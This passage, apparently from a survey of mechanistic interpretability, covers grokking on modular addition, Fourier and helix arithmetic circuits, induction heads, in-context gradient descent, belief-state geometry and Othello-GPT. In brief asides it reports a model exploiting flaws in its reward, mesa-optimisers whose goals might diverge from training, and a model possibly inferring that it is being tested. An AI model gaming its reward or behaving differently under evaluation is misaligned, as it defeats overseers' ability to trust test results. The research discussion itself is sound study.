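| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer leads its neighbours 0 and 2 by only 0.38. With all three frequencies the lead is 3.5, because numbers that are close together on one clock are far apart on another. For *p* = 113, a single frequency would give a lead of about 0.0015, and the network would need very large weights to give the correct answer a high probability. The network Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

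### Evidence from the weights

If this account is right, the weights should consist of a few waves. Nanda and colleagues checked with a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were large in the embedding, and the rest of the network used five of those. The matrix that turns neuron activations into scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, the cosine and sine of the sum's angle explained 93–98% of the variation in the neurons' activations.

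They then intervened on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, whereas removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The parts that the explanation left out were therefore making the network slightly worse, though an explanation usually leaves out something the network needs. When they erased the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly among 113 answers (about 4.73). *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a similar test on other small models trained on modular addition and subtraction, where a handful of Fourier components was again necessary and sufficient.

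The researchers could check this thoroughly because the task has only 12,769 inputs and they could run every one, which nobody can do for a language model.

### Progress before the jump in accuracy

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure when it had formed during training, using two quantities they call progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the scores, so it falls as the Fourier algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those five frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm instead of memorised answers.

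| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network had built the general Fourier algorithm well before its test accuracy jumped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which interferes with the Fourier algorithm until training removes the memorised solution. Weight decay causes this removal because the Fourier algorithm needs smaller weights than a memorised table does.

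It is less clear how essential weight decay is. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularisation, which discourages overly complicated solutions. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run on division. They trained for longer, and the noise from training on small random batches may have had a similar effect to regularisation.

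Grokking is also easy to weaken or remove. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) relate it to the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only in a middle range of sizes, so a network that starts with large weights can memorise first and generalise much later. They used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic data. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found that grokking weakened as the number of inputs to add rose from two to five.

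### Clocks and pizzas

Step 2 is the hardest part of the algorithm to check, because a network has no component that simply multiplies two cosines. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) argues that many networks avoid it. In what the paper calls the Clock algorithm, the network multiplies, as described above. In the Pizza algorithm, it adds the two clock hands as arrows:

(cos *x* + cos *y*, sin *x* + sin *y*) = 2 cos((*x* − *y*)/2) · (cos((*x* + *y*)/2), sin((*x* + *y*)/2))

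The combined arrow points halfway between the two hands, so its direction gives half of the sum's angle, from which the MLP can compute the answer. However, the arrow's length depends on the difference between the inputs. If the hands point in nearly opposite directions, the arrow almost vanishes and that frequency provides little information about the answer. Other frequencies can make up for this, since the two numbers will usually not be opposite on every clock. The paper found that networks switched sharply between the two algorithms as their width and the strength of their attention changed.

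Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network from the original study and looked at the inputs to the MLP neurons at a single frequency. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a flat disc, as expected from adding arrows. They extended the comparison to hundreds of circuits and concluded that both designs use the same algorithm and that the Clock is possible but does not arise naturally.

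Their evidence concerns how the network combines the two angles. It does not cast doubt on the circular embeddings or the ablations, so most of the 2023 explanation still holds. But the researchers disagreed about one step in a one-layer network even though they had every weight, every input and the exact rule behind the data.

### Other groups

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, which is a set with an operation that can always be undone and an identity element that changes nothing (here, 0). Permutations also form a group, where the operation is applying one after another. *A Toy Model of Universality* extends the Fourier algorithm to groups in general by replacing rotations with matrices that combine in the same way as the group's elements. But Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, note that studies of networks trained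 on group operations sometimes recover different algorithms.

Kvinge and colleagues asked whether networks trained only to predict a group's operation also learn facts about the group that a mathematician would notice. For modular addition, they removed every example with a particular number *h* as an input from the training data, then checked whether the network gave the same answer for *h* + *g* and *g* + *h*. The answers agreed more often than chance but far from always. Part of this agreement may come from the transformer's design, which treats the two inputs almost alike.

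The networks showed no sign of having learned the identity element. They failed to predict that adding 0 to a number they had never seen as an input leaves it unchanged. This is a harsh test, because a network has no obvious way to connect an unseen input symbol to the same symbol as an answer. Linear probes did better at finding subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the larger one, but the results varied from run to run. When transformers learned to combine permutations of five objects within 20–50 epochs, the probes could not find one large subgroup. When learning took more than 100 epochs, they could. Two networks with equally good answers can evidently represent the same group quite differently, so generalising from any single trained network calls for caution.

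### Addition in pretrained models

Language models mostly do ordinary addition, but clocks are useful for that too. A clock with 10 positions gives a number's last digit, and one with two positions gives whether the number is even. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles that work like these clocks in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They described the models' representations of numbers below 100 as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

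"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing that number's activations with the helix's approximation of the activations for the right one. This raises the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. The paper also traces how the model computes the sum. A few attention heads move the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

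Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but that label goes further than their evidence because they could not isolate how the MLPs turn two helices into one. The same step is disputed for small networks. Their interventions did show that pretrained models add using periodic representations like those in the small networks.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had instead concluded that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm, and that Fourier features are only part of the mechanism. They found neurons that each follow a simple rule and slightly raise the scores of some answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others may respond because the first number is even. About 200 neurons per layer were enough for accurate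 arithmetic. Switching off all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems.

In a 2025 article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They used a method related to the sparse autoencoder to split the model's computation into features. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, and another determines that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

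The pathway for last digits also operates outside explicit sums. It was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which can be found by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Interventions on the original sum gave less consistent results. A companion article on the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9, but suppressing the one for 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6.

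The companion article argues that its findings fit both earlier accounts, and I think this is mostly right.

A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is both a heuristic and a periodic feature, because it follows a simple rule and its activity repeats every ten numbers. Even in the small networks, each frequency provides only weak evidence for the answer, and the network adds up the evidence from all of them. But the heuristic and periodic accounts don't overlap completely, since some features in Claude, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, have no neat description as waves.

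### Months and weekdays

Questions about the calendar are a sharper test because they involve modular addition. Six months after August is 8 + 6 mod 12, which is February. Language models also arrange the months in a circle, so the obvious prediction from the small networks is that a language model answers by rotating around a clock with 12 positions.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B instead answers questions about months with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied activations from the question about months into "6+8=", it tended to answer 14 (or, oddly, 114) and never named a month. Even when the model got a question about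 months wrong, this method recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases.

The addition still uses periodic features. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one layer's MLP, that fall into groups, each computing the sum for a different period. These periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal numbers rather than months (12) or weekdays (7). The periodic features carried over from the small networks, but the prediction about the whole algorithm failed.

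The likely reason is that Llama, unlike a network trained from scratch on arbitrary symbols, could reuse the decimal addition it had already learned from text. The circle of months was also weaker evidence than it looked, because Prieto and colleagues' toy networks formed one from word statistics alone, without doing any arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) similarly finds that all language models have Fourier structure in how they represent numbers, but that a more usable arrangement appears only with certain data, architectures, tokenisers and optimisers.

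### Hidden progress as a warning sign

Nanda and colleagues studied grokking partly because dangerous abilities might appear abruptly in language models, as some other abilities do when the models grow or train for longer. They cite work by Pan and colleagues in which a model with as little as 30% more parameters began to exploit flaws in its reward. If such an ability forms gradually while the test score stays flat, developers could use a suitable measure to detect it before it appears.

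Modular addition shows that progress can be hidden in this way, but it does not yet provide advance warning of a jump. Calculating restricted loss requires the five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identified from the fully trained network. They acknowledge that their measures are specific to one task and cannot predict when the jump will come. Even related tasks may need different measures. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that one measure tracked grokking well for modular addition and another for modular multiplication.

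How often language models grok during pretraining is also uncertain. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only some of its parts. The study compared memorisation of the training text with performance on benchmarks in mathematics, code and other subjects. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) summarises the evidence on such models as showing that generalisation tends to follow memorisation. This pattern is looser than grokking on modular addition, where the training and test examples come from the same table. Benchmark questions can differ from the training text in many ways, any of which could delay improvement on the benchmark.

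Arithmetic in Pythia-6.9B developed more smoothly. Nikankin and colleagues found that the model's heuristics accumulated gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism. But step 23,000 was the first checkpoint at which the model did arithmetic well, so the study could have missed an earlier abrupt change.

Some alignment researchers doubt that algorithmic tasks can reveal much about aligning language models, because a network that only adds numbers has no representation of what people want. A technique that "aligns" it might therefore fail on a model that has one. This is a good objection to testing alignment techniques on modular addition, but a weaker one to using the task to study how abilities form, or to test how far an explanation can be trusted when every input and weight can be checked.

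## Sequences from a known random process: copying, in-context learning and belief states

A network can store the rule for modular addition in its weights because it is the same in every example. Language models also need information that appears only in the prompt, such as the name of a character in a new story. Researchers use the term in-context learning for the way their predictions improve as they read more of a text, even though their weights do not change. If a sequence comes from a known random process, researchers can compare each of the network's predictions with the best possible one.

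### Copying a repeated sequence

The simplest such process picks a random block of letters and repeats it. Nothing in the context helps to predict the first block, so with an alphabet of 26 letters the average loss on that block cannot fall below ln 26, or about 3.26. On the repeats, a perfect copier has a loss of 0.

Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 that two-layer transformers copy with a pair of attention heads, one in each layer, and named the second one an induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain the mechanism. Take the sequence R K M R. The first head marks each position with the token that came before it:

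| Position | Token | Mark added by the first head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | none |
| 2 | K | "after R" |
| 3 | M | "after K" |
| 4 | R | "after M" |

At position 4, the induction head attends to position 2, which is marked "after R", and raises the probability of the token there, K. If K comes next, the head attends to position 3, which is marked "after K", and predicts M. This works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

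A standard one-layer transformer can't form induction heads, because its only heads attend to positions that don't yet contain information about the preceding token. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* illustrates the difference with a sentence about Doctor Smith. When "Doctor" appears again, a one-layer model can predict "Smith" because it has learned that common names follow "Doctor". If the name is the invented "Gigamuru", the one-layer model fails, but a model with induction heads succeeds.

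*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives how induction heads form in a modified transformer trained on a minimal synthetic task. In this setup, the training time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

Networks trained only on repeated blocks can also learn patterns of prediction that have little use in language. In one informal experiment with blocks of six letters, small transformers learned to assign lower probability to letters that had just appeared, which helps when there are only a few candidates. A two-layer model and a modified one-layer model had similar test losses, 1.40 and 1.24, but on strings made of two different blocks, the two-layer model strongly favoured a return to the first block, while the other somewhat favoured a repeat of the second.

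### Induction heads in language models

Most of the evidence about induction heads comes from models trained on text. Olsson and colleagues used repeated random tokens only as a test, since no model could have memorised them. They counted a head as an induction head if, at a repeated token, it attended to the token that had followed the earlier occurrence and raised that token's probability. They applied this test to 34 transformers trained on web pages, books and code, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

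"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. This difference was below 0.15 early in training, then rose quickly to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither the rise nor induction heads.

The timing could have been a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues trained new models in which each position's key could include part of the previous position's key. This change lets a single layer form induction heads, which normally takes two. The one-layer model now improved abruptly too, and the two-layer model did so earlier than before. They also ablated heads one by one and found that in small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

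The evidence for large models was weaker because Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for them and at most 15 snapshots of each training run. They acknowledged that other mechanisms that need several layers might form in the same period. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that passed the copying test and also matched more abstract patterns. One matched words across English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. This head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type.

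Later work ran some of the missing interventions. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off all the induction heads in pretrained models while they predicted synthetic sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model performed much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

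There is less support for the broader claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) ran ablations on 12 language models and found that few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives a few solved examples of a task, depends mainly on function-vector heads. These heads compute a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". They mattered most in the larger models.

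These results conflict less than they seem to. Olsson and colleagues measured how loss falls over the course of a text, a measure that any kind of copying can improve, while Yin and Steinhardt measured performance on specific tasks. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads during training. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which help with relational tasks and whose outputs can be understood as function vectors.

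The copying mechanism itself therefore transferred to language models, and this held up when researchers intervened on the models. Its relevance to safety is mostly indirect. Olsson and colleagues noted that in-context learning can change a model's behaviour during a long prompt with no further training, so tests with short prompts may miss the change. They also discussed the worry that in-context learning might involve an optimisation process inside the model, but reported no evidence of one.

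### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Later in 2022, another group, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, reported such a process in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They trained small transformers on linear regression. Each prompt contains pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) that follow a rule *y* = *Wx*, and then a new *x* whose *y* the network must predict. The researchers draw a new *W* at random for every prompt, so the network can't store it in its weights and has to infer it from the examples.

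One standard way to do this is gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. It starts with a guess for *W* and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the squared error on the examples. Starting from *W* = 0, one step with learning rate *η* on *N* examples gives

*W* = (*η*/*N*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ

and the prediction for a new input *x* is then

*Wx* = (*η*/*N*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *x*)

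The second formula has the same form as an attention head. The query is *x*, the keys are the *x*ᵢ, the match scores are the products *x*ᵢ · *x*, and the head adds up the values *y*ᵢ weighted by those scores. It differs from a standard head only in that the scores are not rescaled to sum to one. Von Oswald and colleagues call this version linear attention.

Suppose the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), so the true rule is *y* = 3*x*, and the new input is 2. The match scores are 2 and 4. The weighted sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, and with *η*/*N* = 0.1 the head predicts 3. One step of gradient descent gives *W* = 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, so its prediction is also 1.5 × 2 = 3. A second step raises the prediction to 4.5, closer to the correct answer of 6.

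This shows that a head could carry out a gradient step, and the experiments tested whether training produces such a head. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the ones they had constructed by hand. Averaging the trained and constructed weights left the loss unchanged. The layer also performed like gradient descent on inputs larger than any in training, where both became less accurate.

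Real prompts do not put each *x* and its *y* in one token. When the researchers split them into separate tokens, a two-layer network matched the performance of only one gradient step. Its first layer had apparently learned to join each *x* to its *y*, much as the first head in the copying circuit joins each token to the one before it.

### Learned optimisers

Von Oswald and colleagues presented their networks as examples of mesa-optimisers, a concept that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that itself runs a search or optimisation process. Alignment researchers worry about mesa-optimisers because training is based only on a network's outputs. A network could optimise for something that leads to good outputs in training but differs from what the designers wanted, and the difference might show only in new situations.

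The regression networks fit the definition but have few of the properties that make such systems worrying. Their internal objective is to reduce squared error on the examples in the prompt, which closely matches the training objective. They do not choose between actions or plan ahead, and a single layer takes only one optimisation step. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce an optimisation procedure inside a network, but it provides no evidence that such a procedure would acquire a goal different from the training objective. Networks that solve mazes are a more natural place to look for search over actions.

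*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) disputes that the procedure is gradient descent. It argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. In the example above, such a method divides Σ*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ = 15 by Σ*x*ᵢ² = 5 and gets *W* = 3 in one step. Von Oswald and colleagues had already found that deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. To match these networks, they needed a variant, GD++, which also transforms the inputs to correct for curvature.

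The close match for one layer is also less surprising given a later proof, cited in the 2023 paper, that gradient descent is an optimal solution for a single linear attention layer. A well-trained layer is therefore likely to implement it. With standard attention, von Oswald and colleagues found a looser match. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning and offered the extension to language models as a hypothesis. Their experiments used small networks on simple regression problems, so they are not evidence that pretrained models run gradient descent on their prompts.

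### Memorising tasks or learning a general method

More recent work studies when a network adopts one strategy rather than another. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* compares two kinds of predictor for networks trained on a mixture of tasks. A memorising predictor assumes that the prompt comes from one of the training tasks and infers which one. A generalising predictor allows for any task that the researcher's random process could have produced.

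Suppose, for example, that every training sequence comes from one of two coins, which land heads 90% or 10% of the time. A network then reads 100 flips of a new coin, 60 of them heads. The memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the first coin, so it gives heads a probability of about 0.9. A generalising predictor with a uniform prior over biases gives 61/102, or about 0.6. On long sequences from the training coins, both would be nearly right, but the memorising predictor would need fewer flips to become so.

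According to *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), training balances how well a strategy predicts the data against how complex it is, and a network's output is a weighted average of the strategies. Memorising the training tasks should get most of the weight when there are few tasks and less as the number grows, because memorising more tasks makes the strategy more complex.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) makes a finer comparison using Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The researchers train transformers on a fixed number of chains and compare their predictions with four formulas. Two formulas identify which training chain produced the prompt, and two use only the frequencies in the prompt. In each group, one formula uses single symbols and the other uses adjacent pairs. This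 lets the researchers track a network's strategy during training and across different numbers of chains.

This is probably more useful for safety than knowing which regression algorithm a network runs. A developer who tested only on the training coins could not easily tell the two predictors apart, although one makes confident but wrong predictions about a new coin. With a synthetic task, the researcher can calculate what each predictor would output and choose test cases where the predictions differ. That is much harder with a language model, since nobody can list the tasks in its training text.

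### Hidden Markov processes

Unlike in the coin example, the thing to infer in a hidden Markov process changes during the sequence. The process is always in one of several hidden states, and an observer sees only the tokens it emits. At each step, it emits a token with probabilities that depend on its current state, then randomly stays in that state or moves to another.

Suppose there are two states, A and B. State A emits the token *a* with probability 0.8 and *b* with probability 0.2, and state B does the reverse. After each token, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. An observer who knows these numbers can keep a running probability for each state, called the belief state. Write it as a row of numbers *η*. When token *x* arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

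*η′* = *ηT*ₓ / (*ηT*ₓ**1**)

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the matrix *T*ₓ is the probability that a process in state *i* emits *x* and then moves to state *j*. The symbol **1** stands for a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing *x*. Dividing by it makes the new beliefs sum to one.

Start with a belief of 0.5 in each state and suppose the first token is *a*. State A would produce it with probability 0.8 and state B with probability 0.2, so the belief in A rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The process may then have switched, which brings the belief to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the second token is also *a*, the same two steps give 0.592/(0.592 + 0.052) ≈ 0.92 and then about 0.84:

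| Token | Belief in A before | After the token | After a possible switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First *a* | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Second *a* | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The best prediction for the third token is therefore *a* with probability 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.2, or about 0.70. The order of the tokens also matters, because newer evidence counts for more. The belief in A is about 0.43 after *a* and then *b*, but 0.57 after *b* and then *a*.

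### Belief states in small transformers

A network that predicts such sequences perfectly has to distinguish these beliefs, but it need not store them in a simple form. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted that the beliefs would appear as a geometric pattern in the activations. If the process has two hidden states, every possible belief is a point on a line, and with three it is a point in a triangle. For a three-state process called Mess3, the beliefs that can arise form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers could calculate this pattern from the process alone.

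They trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and used linear regression to look for the beliefs in its 64-dimensional residual stream. They found a plane in which the activations formed the predicted fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs, it also appeared in the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

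The fractal does not prove that the network represents beliefs about hidden states. In Mess3, a linear formula converts beliefs into next-token probabilities and back, so a network that stored only those probabilities would show the same pattern. A second process provides better evidence. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. Many of its 36 belief states imply the same next-token probabilities but different probabilities for later tokens. Shai and colleagues found that distances between points in the network's representation closely matched distances between the true beliefs (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). Next-token probabilities explained the distances much less well (*R*² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers.

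So a network trained only to predict the next token can keep information that matters only for later tokens. It did not have to represent the beliefs linearly, since somebody had built a transformer by hand that solves the same task without doing so. Shai and colleagues studied processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and did not test whether the network used the representation to update its beliefs.

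The formula above updates beliefs one token at a time, whereas an attention head reads all the earlier tokens in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) adapted the formula to this parallel processing in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. Their version predicted the attention patterns and embeddings of trained transformers in detail.

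Size is a harder problem, because a belief about everything relevant in a real text would need far more dimensions than a residual stream has. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes into one stream of tokens, with nothing to show that there were five. A joint belief about all of them varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained network, 11 dimensions explained 95% of the variation in the activations, but a joint representation would have needed 135. When the researchers added noise that made separate beliefs inaccurate, the networks still learned separate beliefs first and used more dimensions only later.

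In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) moved closer to real language by having a pretrained model write ordinary-looking text while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction followed a hidden Markov process: at each token it had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A 110-million-parameter transformer, trained from scratch on this text, tracked the correct belief moderately well (*R*² = 0.49). But a control model trained on text whose hidden variable jumped at random among the eight directions scored 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score came from recognising each direction's effect on the text. The models differed more clearly in how they arranged the eight states. Out of 2,520 possible orders around a ring, the true one fitted the main model's activations best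 but did not stand out in the control's.

### Belief states in language models

Researchers have looked for belief states in pretrained models in two ways. One is to search a model's activations on ordinary text, as Levinson (2026) did with Gemma-2-9B in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looking for groups of features that form a triangle or a similar shape. Of 13 candidates, 5 passed a test of whether position within the shape predicts the next token better than any single feature does. Only one of these also had a high steering score, and it seemed to distinguish first, second and third person. Randomly assembled groups often steered the model about as well as the real candidates, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Nobody knows the true hidden states of ordinary text, so Levinson could not compare the shapes with correct belief states.

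The other approach puts sequences from the known process in the prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. They designed 30 of these processes for the study, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From that point, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a peak *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process.

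Those scores are less impressive than they look, because probes also did surprisingly well on activations from much simpler sequences with little or no memory. The comparisons between processes are more convincing. Probes usually found the information that beliefs contained and next-token probabilities did not, and they found almost no extra information when theory predicted none.

Balcells and colleagues also intervened by replacing the part of the activations that represented the belief at the last ten positions with the part for a different belief. In the later layers, this intervention moved the model's predictions towards those that the new belief implied, sometimes as accurately as the unmodified model predicts from its real context. Inserting an unrelated belief did not have this effect. However, a belief also determines the next-token probabilities, so changing those alone might have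 produced the result. They could not settle whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared 12 pretrained models with several known algorithms on 75 hidden Markov processes and found that no single algorithm matched the models throughout. Some of the best-matching algorithms keep no running belief and use only a fixed number of recent tokens. A one-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on one process did the same, and its output weights almost exactly matched the best formula for a window of eight tokens.

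The two accounts are hard to separate because old evidence fades. In the two-state example, each later step reduces an old token's effect on the log-odds of A by at least a fifth, so at most about a tenth is left after ten steps. A network that used only the last ten or so tokens would therefore give nearly the right belief without updating a belief at each step. For most processes in the Balcells study, the best-studied model predicted about as well as a formula that used the last three to five tokens, although its activations contained more information than its predictions used. The geometry therefore transferred to pretrained models, at least for selected processes in artificial prompts, but it is unclear whether the updating mechanism did.

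Belief states could matter for safety because a model may infer things about its situation that it never states. Shai and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a language model has to infer from the conversation what kind of user it has. It might also infer whether the conversation is a test, and an evaluator would want to read that belief directly. The theory could indicate what shape to look for, but it describes an ideal predictor. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that such a description does not predict how a network will generalise to sequences left out of training. Evaluators would also have no formula for the correct belief in a real conversation, so they could not check a probe the way these experiments did.

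## Othello, chess and mazes: does predicting moves build a model of the board?

A board game is also a process with a hidden state if the network sees only the names of the moves. It has far more possible states than the hidden Markov processes had, but the moves fully determine the board, so a researcher can compute the exact board at every step. The network gets neither the board nor the rules, so if its activations contain the board, it has reconstructed the board from the moves.

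Some critics hold that a language model can predict the next token well using only a long list of correlations, without representing whatever produced the text. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested this using the game of Othello.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Suppose Black opens at F4. The white disc on E4 now lies between black discs on D4 and F4, so it turns black, and White can reply only at D3, F3 or F5. The network receives only the token F4 and should divide its probability among those three squares. The legal replies depend on the colour of the disc on E4, but the input doesn't include E4. The vocabulary has no token for that square,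 because every game starts with discs on the four central squares and no move can be played there.

Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its top prediction on new games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A second network, trained on about 112,000 championship games, had an error rate of 5.17%. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed all games that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, from the random training data. A network trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of 0.02%.

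They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, got the error down to 1.7%. Nonlinear probes trained on an untrained network had an error of about 25%, so the probe alone does not explain the low error.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe gave a different colour for one disc. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In the example above, turning E4 back to white would make F3 illegal and C4, E6 and G4 legal. No legal game leads to that board. On 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, the predictions had an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves with the intervention, compared with 2.68 without it. On 1,000 unreachable boards,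 the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The unreachable boards are the better evidence, since the network cannot have learned the right moves for them from its training games.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network stored the board in a linear form, although Li and colleagues had concluded that the form was essentially nonlinear. They trained linear probes on the same network, but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, rather than by its colour. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

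The new labels contain the same information as the old ones to anyone who knows whose turn it is:

| Player to move | Disc belongs to | Colour of disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | Black |
| Black | Opponent | White |
| White | Player to move | White |
| White | Opponent | Black |

But a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum. Suppose the network has one direction for whether a disc belongs to the player to move, and another for which player that is. Black discs are then in the first and last rows of the table, and no weighted sum of the two directions separates those rows from the middle ones. A nonlinear probe can separate them, which is why it succeeded with the original labels.

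Encoding discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than by colour suits the task, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. It also made interventions simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream changed a disc's owner about as effectively as the earlier method, with an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc from the network's representation of the board, with an average of 0.02 errors.

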